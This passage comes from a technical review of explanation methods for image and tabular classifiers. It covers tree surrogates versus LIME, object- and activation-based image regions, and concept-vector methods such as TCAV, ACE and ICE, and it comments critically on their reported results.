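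Splitting the sample into more groups makes purity look better, since further cuts never raise the sample's impurity and a group with one row is always pure. A purity score therefore means little without the number of groups. The surrogate's fit in the "not bad" example has the opposite weakness, because merging parts made it look better.

Sokol and Flach took account of this when they compared trees with quartiles on four standard datasets (wine, breast cancer, Boston house prices and diabetes). Trees reached a similar purity with fewer groups. On the housing data, a tree needed 80 leaves to beat quartile ranges that divided the rows into 441 groups, and on the diabetes data it needed 224 leaves to beat 428 groups.

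These figures show that trees make better use of their cuts than quartiles do, but not how well the cuts would match a real classifier's predictions on new rows. Sokol and Flach fitted and scored the trees on the same rows, and they used the true labels because the experiment had no classifier. The housing data also have only 506 rows and the diabetes data 442, so most of the quartile groups contain a single row, and the winning diabetes tree has about two patients per leaf.

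The same experiment compared global with local fitting. A global tree uses the whole dataset, so all explanations share its cuts. A local tree uses only rows near the case being explained, which Sokol and Flach defined as those within 60 per cent of the largest distance between any two rows. The trees' advantage over quartiles was clearest with local fitting. This would make sense if, for example, a lender's classifier had an age threshold of 25 for applicants with a guarantor and 40 for everyone else. Global ranges would need both cuts, while local ranges could omit the one irrelevant to the applicant.

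### Better ranges under a linear surrogate

LIME's "same or other" encoding ignores all cuts except those directly around the case, so even good cuts can go unused. In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) therefore recommend class-aware ranges with at most three per column, enough for the case's own range and one on either side.

Their 2020 paper constructs an example with two columns and two grids of ranges, one that ignores the classifier's predictions and one that follows them. In both grids, the cell containing the case being explained holds half of the sampled rows that share its range in the first column and a third of those that share its range in the second. If the average predictions for those rows also match between the grids, a linear surrogate without a constant gives the same two coefficients for both, because the coefficients depend only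 on those shares and averages. A reader therefore could not tell from the explanation which grid followed the classifier.

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, eight years before LIME, avoids the "same or other" encoding by turning whole rules into parts. As Sokol and Flach describe it, RuleFit trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and extracts logical rules from it. Each rule becomes a binary entry, equal to 1 for rows that satisfy it, and a linear model assigns the weights. A rule such as "age over 40 and income under 30,000" can express a combination of columns that separate ranges cannot. To explain an existing classifier this way, one would train the forest on the classifier's predictions.

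However, the rules overlap. If one tree contains "$x \geq 6.1$" and another "$x \geq 6.2$", the two entries have the same value on nearly every row, so many ways of dividing the weight between them fit almost equally well. Sokol and Flach object to this overlap in RuleFit because linear coefficients can be read as separate contributions only if the entries are reasonably independent.

### When the tree is also the explanation

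A tree fitted to the classifier's outputs can replace the linear model. The tree already contains the ranges, and the path from its root to a leaf shows which ranges lead to which prediction. For tabular data, the tree can use the original columns directly, so there is no binary code to decode, and ranges on opposite sides of the case being explained remain separate.

Sokol and colleagues illustrate this in *bLIMEy* with the "two moons" data, 1,000 artificial points forming two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. They trained a random forest to tell the colours apart and explained its prediction for one point. A linear surrogate on the raw coordinates gave weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and put part of the red crescent on the wrong side of its boundary. The surrogate tree gave usable rules, predicting blue if the horizontal coordinate was at most 0.265 or the vertical one was above 0.609,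 and red if the vertical one was at most 0.609 and the horizontal one was between 0.295 and 0.528.

The tree's regions clearly follow the forest's boundary better in the plots. But Sokol and colleagues chose the point carefully, reported no fidelity score, and compared the tree with a version of LIME that had no ranges. The rules also leave a gap between 0.265 and 0.295.

Sokol and Flach (2025) tested tree surrogates on a larger scale in *LIMETREE*. They explained the top three classes for every input. Each tree predicts the probabilities of several classes at once, whereas LIME explains each class separately, and its explanations can be hard to reconcile. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors over the three classes, averaged over the altered inputs with more weight on those close to the original. Lower losses are better. In the table below, a "two-thirds tree" has a depth of about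 two-thirds the number of parts.

| Data and classifier | LIME | Two-thirds tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Forest Covertypes, neural network | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The trees do better in every comparison, often by a factor of five or more. *LIMETREE* describes this as better fidelity at two-thirds of LIME's complexity, but that figure understates the trees' complexity because it compares a tree's depth with a count of coefficients. For an image with eight patches, LIME gives eight coefficients per class, while a tree five levels deep can have 32 leaves. A complete tree has 256 leaves, one for every possible mask, so it is a lookup table and its loss is guaranteed to be zero.

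Sokol and Flach reply that nobody has to read the whole tree. A program can search it for answers to particular questions, and those answers stay short however large the tree grows. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, the network's top label was "tennis ball", at 99 per cent. Hiding the ball changed the prediction to "golden retriever", at 97 per cent. A search of the tree also found the smallest set of patches to hide so that the network would predict "golden retriever" with the ball still visible. The set had three patches, and the probability was only 54 per cent. The tree can therefore be used to answer questions about what would have to change to get a different prediction, which a list of coefficients answers poorly.

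For both tables, the trees split on the same binary entries that LIME used, which came from quartiles. The comparison therefore shows that a tree beats a linear model over fixed ranges, but it provides little evidence about learned ranges. Even the complete trees made errors, because rows with different predictions can share a binary code and a leaf gives all of them the same output.

Another variant in the study replaces each leaf's average with the classifier's output on one representative input, the one with the fewest parts removed. On ImageNet, where a mask determines the altered image exactly, the loss stayed at 0.005 with slightly deeper trees. On the wine data, it rose to 0.58 because one row poorly represented the others in its leaf.

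It is uncertain whether people can use these trees. Sokol and Flach ran a pilot study with eight participants, most of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw both LIME explanations and trees, and predicted how the presence of one object would affect the network's confidence in another. They answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with the trees than with LIME. However, all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand difficult or very difficult.

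### What fitted ranges cost

A tree can only find a threshold if the samples lie on both sides of it. On the Iris flower data, Sokol and colleagues drew 150 points around one flower with several sampling methods, and some of the methods had difficulty reaching the nearest place where the classifier's prediction changes. If all samples get the same output, no split lowers the impurity, so the tree finds no threshold.

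With few samples per leaf, the tree may instead find thresholds that the classifier doesn't use. If a leaf has two positive and two negative samples, a column unrelated to the classifier will separate them perfectly by chance one time in three. With ten such columns, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 per cent. The tree may then include a cut that a fresh sample would not reproduce. Limiting the depth and scoring the tree on new queries both help, though the first loses some detail and the second takes more computing time.

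Local ranges also make explanations harder to compare. Two loan applicants may get different age ranges, so a weight of 0.3 on "age" means something different for each, and retraining the classifier can move the ranges. Quartiles avoid both problems. Sokol and Flach think this is a poor reason to keep quartiles, and liken using them to cutting up one photograph along the superpixels of another. Their objection seems right for someone who wants to understand a single decision, but an auditor who needs to compare many decisions may reasonably prefer fixed ranges.

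The thresholds may mean nothing to the reader. Sokol and Flach observe that people think of "high sugar content" rather than 70 grams per 100, and a tree's thresholds need not match any such idea. Rounding 6.15 to 6 makes the rule easier to remember but mislabels part of the range. Rules over many columns can also become too long to follow, although several conditions on the same column combine into one range.

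Finally, each cut involves only one column, so every boundary runs parallel to an axis. Suppose two columns each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 whenever the first is larger than the second. The best single cut gets a quarter of cases wrong. A staircase of ten equal steps, with twenty leaves, still gets 2.5 per cent wrong, and none of its twenty rules contains the comparison between the two numbers. Photographs are harder still, because each column is a single pixel, and a threshold on one pixel's brightness doesn't describe anything a person would recognise.

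## Image regions taken from another network or from the classifier's activations

In photographs, LIME's colour-based regions often split objects or join them to the background. One remedy is to take the regions from a second network trained to outline objects. These regions make more sense to people, but they are the same for any classifier. The other remedy is to group pixels by the activations of the classifier being explained, so different classifiers can produce different regions.

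### Objects outlined by Segment Anything

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) took their regions from Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline the objects in an image. Their method, DSEG-LIME, changes only LIME's encoding step. It runs Segment Anything from a grid of 32 points per side and discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels.

The outlines can overlap, because a point on a jacket may produce both the jacket and the person wearing it. DSEG-LIME therefore arranges them in a tree. For two outlines $s_1$ and $s_2$, it calculates the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$:

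$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}.$$

If the share is high enough, $s_2$ becomes a branch of $s_1$. The first explanation uses only the outlines at the top of the tree, such as whole people and cars, and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest region. LIME then hides regions and fits its surrogate as usual. The user can ask for a second round, which splits the most important regions into their branches and runs LIME again. When a network labelled a photograph of a horse-zebra hybrid "zebra", the first round highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted areas with zebra-like markings.

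Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 images with the EfficientNetB4 network, using 256 masks per image. They tuned four older segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as Segment Anything, which gave 21 on average. The table shows the results with LIME's ordinary surrogate. "Hiding" counts the images whose predicted class changed when the highlighted regions were hidden, and "showing" counts those that kept their class when only the highlighted regions were visible. Higher is better for both. The last column gives the average rating from 87 people on a scale of 1 to 5.

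| Source of regions | Hiding | Showing | Share of image highlighted | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

Object regions did far better when hidden, but no better than Watershed when shown alone. Some of the advantage may be because the experiment painted hidden regions in their mean colour. This erases little from the nearly uniform patches that SLIC and quickshift produce, but more from an outlined object, which may contain many colours.

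In the second round, after DSEG-LIME had split the important objects, the hiding score fell from 72 to 45, although the highlighted share only fell from 0.17 to 0.16. Most of the advantage therefore apparently comes from removing an entire object at once rather than from highlighting a larger area. The advantage also depends on the classifier. Segment Anything beat SLIC by 56 to 40 on ResNet-101, by 82 to 74 on a vision transformer, and by only 67 to 64 on ConvNeXt.

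In a deletion test, where lower scores are better, changing the version of LIME reversed the ranking of Segment Anything and SLIC. With the ordinary LIME surrogate, Segment Anything scored 1.12 and SLIC 0.81. With three modified versions, Segment Anything's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC's hardly changed.

The ratings are the clearest result, with participants giving Segment Anything the top mark in 60 per cent of comparisons. Knab and colleagues asked them which image best explained the predicted concept, so the ratings show that people find object regions sensible, but not whether the classifier uses them. A region shaped like an airliner looks like a good explanation of "airliner" even if the classifier relied on the runway.

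Segment Anything can also fail to separate an object from its background. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the entire image as one region, so LIME had no separate regions to compare, whereas SLIC's patches at least allowed an explanation.

Explain Any Concept (Sun and colleagues, 2023) also starts from Segment Anything's regions. It scores them with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the parts by a rule from game theory, and it uses the classifier's internal representations to compute the scores. Knab and colleagues compared it with DSEG-LIME on 50 images, using a ResNet. Hiding the regions in the explanation changed 38 predictions for Explain Any Concept and 27 for DSEG-LIME, while showing only those regions preserved 35 and 20. Both methods get their regions from the same source, so most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds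 per image, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it does not work with every kind of model.

### Concepts removed by a generative model

Recognisable regions don't help much if LIME replaces them with flat colour. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) therefore changes the decoding as well. Its framework, UnCLE, uses one pretrained model to list the concepts in an input and another to produce versions without some of them. For images, Segment Anything finds the objects and a diffusion model repaints the scene without the chosen ones. For text, language models list the topics or opinions in a review and rewrite it to keep some and drop others. Each entry of $z'$ records whether a concept is present.

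The rest of the explainer stays the same, so UnCLE works with several methods. Liu and colleagues applied it to four:

- LIME.
- Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear surrogate with sample weights chosen to approximate SHAP's scores.
- Anchors, which looks for a few parts that nearly guarantee the prediction whatever happens to the others.
- LORE, which fits a decision tree and extracts rules for the prediction and for changes that would overturn it.

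They first checked whether the generated samples matched the requests. Language-model rewrites matched 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and repainted images 98 per cent of the time. These checks cover only the listed concepts, but a rewritten review might also become shorter or more polite, and the classifier might respond to that. For two of the four text datasets, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and judged whether the rewrites contained them. When a model generates the sample from $z'$, the same $z'$ can also produce a different picture each time, a problem that LIME otherwise has only with tables.

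UnCLE improved all four methods across text classifiers, image classifiers and a model that answers questions about pictures. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, Liu and colleagues removed the most important parts in order and measured the average fall in the probability of the original output. UnCLE increased that fall by 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for Kernel SHAP. With LIME, the share of altered inputs for which the question-answering model, Qwen2.5-VL, still gave its original answer fell from 21.2 to 5.1 per cent. Anchors' rules were correct an average of 13 percentage points more often, and they applied to 11 percentage points more of the altered inputs.

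These gains are large, but the removal test removes a share of the parts rather than a share of the pixels. Removing the top tenth of a list of objects can erase much more of a photograph than removing the top tenth of a list of small patches, so the test may favour large parts.

UnCLE also predicted more accurately than Explain Any Concept whether an altered image would keep its label. On ImageNet photographs classified by YOLOv8, UnCLE's combined explanations were right 92.4 per cent of the time and Explain Any Concept's 82.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested this on images altered at the level of concepts, which is how UnCLE obtains its training samples. In a study with 18 graduate students, predictions that a new image would keep its label were right 72 per cent of the time among those who saw UnCLE's rules and 64 per cent among those who saw Explain Any Concept's weights. The explanations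 differed in form as well as in their parts, so the study provides little evidence about the regions.

A person can also supply the regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an object or upload a mask, and an algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside it into smaller patches. The user can also recolour, move or rotate the selected object. In one photograph of a skin lesion, a colour change moved the network's prediction from a mole (55 per cent) to a benign keratosis (99.8 per cent). As in the sepia example, a test that only hides patches could not have produced this result.

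### Clustering the classifier's activations

*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) describes a six-step method for computing image regions from the classifier's hidden layers. These regions, called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), show which parts of an image the classifier treats alike, which outlines from Segment Anything or from a person cannot do.

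1. Run the image through the classifier and save the activations from several layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called channels, and each channel responds to some pattern across the image.
2. Enlarge every grid to a common size by interpolation, so that each pixel has one activation per channel.
3. For each pixel and each layer, divide the list of activations by its length, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate.
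4. Divide the result by one plus the layer's number of channels.
5. Join the lists from all chosen layers into one long list per pixel.
6. Group the pixels with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats.

If $a_i(p)$ is the list of activations at pixel $p$ in layer $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of channels, then k-means receives

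$$v(p) = \left[\frac{a_1(p)}{(1 + c_1)\,\lVert a_1(p)\rVert},\; \ldots,\; \frac{a_L(p)}{(1 + c_L)\,\lVert a_L(p)\rVert}\right].$$

The fourth step gives shallower layers much more weight in the clustering than deeper ones. In ResNet18, Boubekki and colleagues mostly use the last three of five depths, where the layers have 128, 256 and 512 channels. Every layer's list has length 1 after the third step, and the fourth reduces these lengths to 1/129, 1/257 and 1/513. K-means compares squared distances, so the same change in direction counts about $(513/129)^2 \approx 16$ times as much in the shallowest of these layers as in the deepest. When Boubekki and colleagues left out the third and fourth steps, the regions became less meaningful for ResNet18 and ResNet50 but stayed good for VGG16, an older network.

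The formula contains no pixel coordinates, so distant areas can belong to one cluster. In a photograph of a monkey, the white tail formed a separate patch but shared a cluster with the white fur on the back. SLIC's formula includes position, so it divided a uniform stretch of sea into something like a grid.

Shallow layers produce regions that follow strong edges and colour changes, while deeper layers produce simpler regions that often correspond to objects. With a vision transformer, the method produced many stray fragments, so it does not suit every network equally well.

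### The person and the watermark

Boubekki and colleagues mainly used STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cars, birds and ships. One picture shows a person near a car. With five clusters, the segmentation followed the person's outline but grouped her with the wheels. They found this "comforting" because STL-10 has no class for humans, and they infer that the person was not relevant to the classifier. SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm, by contrast, had isolated parts of her by following edges.

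That inference is uncertain, because the grouping depends on the settings as well as on the classifier. The person got her own region when the same three layers were grouped into ten clusters instead of five, and also with five clusters when shallower layers were included. A classifier with no class for humans can also use a person as evidence for "car" if people often stand near cars in the training photographs. Clustering shows only that two areas produce similar activations. To find out whether the person affects the prediction, one would have to hide her and run the classifier again.

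Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations from all the training images of birds together, which gave ten clusters with the same meaning in every image. Cluster 8 contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and in one photograph it also contained a watermark. An algorithm that divides each photograph by colour would have no basis for connecting a watermark with a bird's head. The connection suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a bird, which somebody could test by removing the watermark.

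Boubekki and colleagues didn't run that test. They used several saliency methods, which score each pixel's importance, to see how much importance each one gave to Cluster 8:

- Integrated gradients is the method whose scores LIME nearly reproduces for simple networks.
- LRP passes the prediction backwards through the layers.
- Grad-CAM++ combines a layer's activation maps using gradients.
- RISE averages random masks according to the classifier's output.
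- XRAI averages pixel scores over regions from several runs of Felzenszwalb's algorithm, so it takes its regions from the image and its scores from the classifier.

The table gives the average saliency in Cluster 8 and in the other clusters, separately for photographs that the network classified correctly and wrongly.

| Method | Correct: Cluster 8 | Correct: others | Wrong: Cluster 8 | Wrong: others |
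|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.413 |
| LRP | 0.328 | 0.182 | 0.312 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.367 | 0.428 | 0.375 | 0.436 |
| RISE | 0.535 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| XRAI | 0.544 | 0.358 | 0.533 | 0.377 |

LRP, RISE and XRAI all ranked Cluster 8 first on correctly classified photographs. On misclassified ones, only RISE ranked a different cluster first. Boubekki and colleagues take this as a sign that RISE's scores track the prediction better. But the differences are small, and the methods give conflicting results on whether Cluster 8 matters more than average, so the table doesn't establish whether the classifier relies on it.

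### Finding birds with the clusters

A second experiment tested whether the regions match real objects, using CUBv2, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with a box marking the bird's position in each photograph. Boubekki and colleagues averaged each method's pixel scores within regions, drew a box around the high-scoring area, and measured its overlap with the true box. The overlap is the area shared by both boxes divided by the area they cover together. For ResNet18 with ten clusters, the table shows the percentage of photographs in which the overlap reached 70 per cent.

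| Method | Pixel scores alone | Averaged over SLIC | Averaged over NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 24.0 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.9 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| RISE | 5.7 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| XRAI | 6.0 | 6.2 | 11.3 |

The activation-based regions improved the scores of every method in this table, while SLIC's regions barely helped or lowered them. Boubekki and colleagues call the improvement consistent across networks. It held in 14 of 15 combinations of network and method; the exception was LRP on VGG16, which fell from 44.9 to 36.7 per cent. At the easier threshold of 30 per cent overlap, the activation-based regions lowered the scores of three of the five methods on ResNet18.

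These results are good evidence that the clusters follow the outlines of birds. They are weaker evidence about what the classifier uses, because the true boxes record where people saw a bird. If a network identified a species by its usual branch, explaining its prediction would require a region around the branch, but that region would count as an error in this test.

On another test, an explanation can score well without being sensible. The test hides the least important regions first and gives a higher score the longer the classifier's own score stays high. Boubekki and colleagues searched for the order that scored best on one photograph of a bird. The order they found hid the bird first, which left a bird-shaped hole, and the network still recognised the bird.

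The regions also vary between runs, because k-means starts from random centres. The paper includes two different partitions of the car picture made with the same network, layers and number of clusters. In ten overlaid runs on other pictures, the boundaries varied around a stable average. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, gives the same result every time but takes longer. Computing the regions with k-means takes about 16 milliseconds per image on ResNet18, compared with 2.6 for SLIC.

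### Putting activation-based regions to work

Boubekki and colleagues paired their regions with existing saliency methods, so using them inside LIME would extend their work. This would be simple to implement, since each cluster becomes an entry of $x'$ and decoding a 0 hides all of that cluster's pixels. Five clusters give only 32 possible masks, so LIME could query the model on every one and avoid sampling error. But if k-means draws new regions on each run, the entries change and their coefficients are no longer comparable. A user would have to fix the clustering first and report its variation separately.

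A recent method by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, comes close to this. It explains CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of small squares and computes a list of activations for each. The method, called CCI, groups these lists with k-means and removes one cluster at a time. For each cluster it calculates

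$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k,$$

where $s$ is the original match score and $s_k$ is the score without cluster $k$. A larger fall means a more important cluster.

CCI removes clusters inside the network, so it needs no fill colour. A transformer updates each square's activations using a weighted mix of the other squares. CCI sets the weights on the removed squares to zero in every layer, so their content cannot reach the final score. Both the encoding and the decoding therefore depend on the classifier.

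On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests pixel by pixel, replacing deleted pixels with noise. CLIP's average accuracy under deletion was 0.181 with CCI's ranking and 0.246 with the next best method's. Under insertion, it was 0.418 against 0.384. The tests are a reasonably independent check because they alter pixels, whereas CCI obtained its ranking by changing weights inside the network. The comparison did not include LIME.

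Unlike LIME, CCI fits no surrogate and never removes two clusters together. If either of two clusters would be enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. LIME would give weight to each, because some of its random masks hide both.

Score-CAM skips the clustering and uses the classifier's activation maps directly as masks. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the method enlarges each map to the size of the image, masks the image with it, and uses the classifier's output as the map's weight. If $M_k$ is the enlarged map, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the basic explanation is

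$$S = \sum_k f(x \odot M_k)\,M_k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image and the map pixel by pixel. Bright areas of the map leave the image visible and dark areas fade it out. The last block of ResNet18 has 512 channels, so one explanation needs 512 queries.

Unlike LIME's masks, these masks have soft edges and overlap, and the classifier determines their shape. There is also no surrogate whose errors could be measured. A map that is bright over most of the image may get a high weight simply because it leaves most of the image visible. The reader sees only the final sum, which combines a map that covers a bird's head and one that covers a watermark into the same heatmap.

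*DD-CAM* (2026) does the masking inside the network. It saves the activations at a late layer, switches off some of the channels or image squares, and runs only the remaining layers. It searches for a small set of channels or squares that is enough to preserve the prediction. In a convolutional network, it switches off whole channels, so the entries of the representation are no longer image regions.

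### When the two kinds of region disagree

Merging regions can hide which object affects the prediction. In a made-up version of the car picture, the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9 when the wheels are visible and 0.3 when they are hidden, whether or not the person is visible. If Segment Anything provides separate regions for the wheels and the person, LIME gives the wheels a weight of 0.6 and the person zero. If the activation-based regions join the two, LIME gives the combined region a weight of 0.6. Both surrogates match every output on their own masks, but the second explanation highlights a person who has no effect on the prediction.

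Separating everything has a drawback too, since it can understate how much a prediction depends on similar regions. Suppose another classifier outputs 0.8 if it receives either a lawn or a hedge, and 0.2 if both are hidden. With separate regions, the output averages 0.8 with the lawn and 0.5 without it, so LIME gives the lawn a weight of 0.3, and the hedge gets the same. Either region could then easily rank below an object that matters less than the two together. If the classifier's activations put the lawn and hedge in one cluster, that cluster gets a weight of 0.6, which shows how much the prediction depends on greenery.

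Regions taken from another network can hide a small feature that the classifier relies on. DSEG-LIME removes outlines under 500 pixels and assigns their area to a neighbouring region. A small watermark or the identification code on a scanned document could therefore disappear into the background. Earlier research cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that such codes affected 25 to 50 per cent of predictions on their dataset. Users can lower the threshold, but they have no reason to if they don't suspect a watermark.

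An external outline is better for questions about a known object, such as whether a patient's pacemaker affects a diagnosis, because it isolates the object regardless of the classifier's activations. Activation-based regions are more useful for finding cues that nobody thought to outline. In either case, the explanation should be checked by hiding the region and rerunning the classifier.

Agarwal and colleagues combine the two sources. They use CCI to find the regions behind CLIP's mistakes, then compare those regions with outlines of the main object from GroundedSAM, a version of Segment Anything that accepts text descriptions. This separates errors driven by the object from those driven by the background. They applied the method to CounterAnimals, a benchmark with an "easy" and a "hard" set of animal photographs. Researchers had attributed the lower accuracy on the hard set to unusual backgrounds.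 CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of those errors, respectively. Far more came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

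## Concepts found in the classifier's hidden layers

A region shows which part of the input affected the classifier's prediction, but not which feature of that part mattered. Some evidence, such as the sepia tone in the "retro" example, is not confined to any one region. Both problems arise because the entries of $x'$ represent parts of the input. Several methods avoid these problems by using entries that describe the network's activations instead.

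These methods cut the network at one hidden layer. Everything before the cut is a function $\phi$ that turns the input into activations $h$, and everything after it is a function $\psi$ that turns $h$ into the output $y$:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; h \;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\; y, \qquad f(x) = \psi(\phi(x)).$$

A concept vector $v_k$ is a direction in the space of activations that is supposed to stand for a concept such as "stripes". In the simplest version, the concept's score is $v_k \cdot h$, which is large when the activations point strongly in that direction. With $K$ concept vectors, the interpretable representation is

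$$x' = (v_1 \cdot h,\; \ldots,\; v_K \cdot h).$$

The entries are now amounts rather than zeros and ones, and decoding maps them back to $h$ rather than to an altered photograph. These methods are therefore not model-agnostic, because the user needs access to the network's internals.

### Vectors from a person's examples

The most direct way to find a concept vector is to show the network examples of the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To define "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at the chosen layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. For some concepts,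 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

TCAV then measures how the output for a class $c$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S_c(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\psi_c(h + \epsilon v) - \psi_c(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla \psi_c(h) \cdot v.$$

Here $\psi_c$ is the logit for the class, the network's raw output before conversion to a probability. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_c(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit in 90 per cent of zebra photographs.

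Unlike LIME's weights, the TCAV score describes a whole class. $S_c(x)$, however, is defined for each image, even one that does not contain the concept. TCAV can therefore measure how the classifier's output for a horse photograph would respond to stripes, whereas LIME could not assign a weight to the missing word "unsubscribe" in the spam example.

The score depends only on the sign of $S_c(x)$, so a concept that raises the output by a tiny amount in every image gets the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the size of $S_c(x)$ instead.

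Even a random set of images produces a vector, so a vector may not represent a meaningful concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" although it had a high score for zebras.

The test cannot detect what else the examples have in common. If most of the striped photographs show animals outdoors, the vector will partly stand for "outdoors". *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that concept directions trained on imperfect labels remain optimal for the true concept as long as the labelling errors are unrelated to the features the network has learned. A consistent background can therefore distort the vector a lot, while a few random labelling mistakes have little effect.

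Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written at the bottom, and varied the share of wrong words between networks. They then tested each network without captions to see how far it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who saw heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

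### Vectors from clustered segments

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each one three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, object parts and textures. It stretches every segment to the network's input size and records the activations in a late layer. It then uses k-means to group segments with similar activations, discards the outliers, and ranks the groups by TCAV score.

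People found the groups easy to recognise. Thirty participants correctly identified the odd one out of six segments 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts labelled by hand. Some groups were surprising. For basketball photographs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

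The researchers also tested the concepts by altering photographs. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify over 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. They then scattered examples of a class's top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network still chose the right class more than 80 per cent of the time, so its predictions for these classes depended little on how the parts were arranged.

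ACE has some of the same difficulties as LIME, because SLIC draws the segment boundaries without using the classifier. It is also impossible to turn ACE's list of concepts back into a prediction and measure what the list leaves out, because a segment either belongs to a group or does not, and ACE discards many segments.

### Vectors from matrix factorisation

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, made the process reversible. Their method, ICE, takes the list of activations at each position in a convolutional layer's grid. It stacks the lists from all photographs of a class into one large table $V$, then looks for two smaller tables such that

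$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, $S$ records how much of each concept is present at each position, and $U$ is the remainder, which the algorithm minimises. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because no entry of $P$ or $S$ is negative, concepts can only add to one another, so they tend to be separate parts such as eyes and mouths.

ICE normally uses the last convolutional layer. In many networks, such as ResNet-50, the remaining steps only average over the positions and apply a linear layer, so the output for a class is exactly

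$$y = \sum_k \bar{s}_k\,(p_k \cdot w) + \bar{u} \cdot w + b,$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the concept's average score over the image, $p_k$ its vector, $\bar{u}$ the average remainder, and $w$ and $b$ the network's own weights and constant for the class. The sum over concepts is a linear surrogate much like LIME's. But its coefficients $p_k \cdot w$ come from the network rather than from a fit to samples, so they are the same for every image. The term $\bar{u} \cdot w$ is the part of the output that the concepts miss.

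Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by rebuilding the activations from the concept scores, without the remainder, and running the rest of the network on them. They recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the output changed. They compared NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that capture the most variation and allows negative values. PCA had the best fidelity, NMF was a close second, and k-means was worst.

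They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted area to one of five concepts. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA's concepts preserved the most information but were the hardest to recognise. NMF is a sensible compromise, although its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception.

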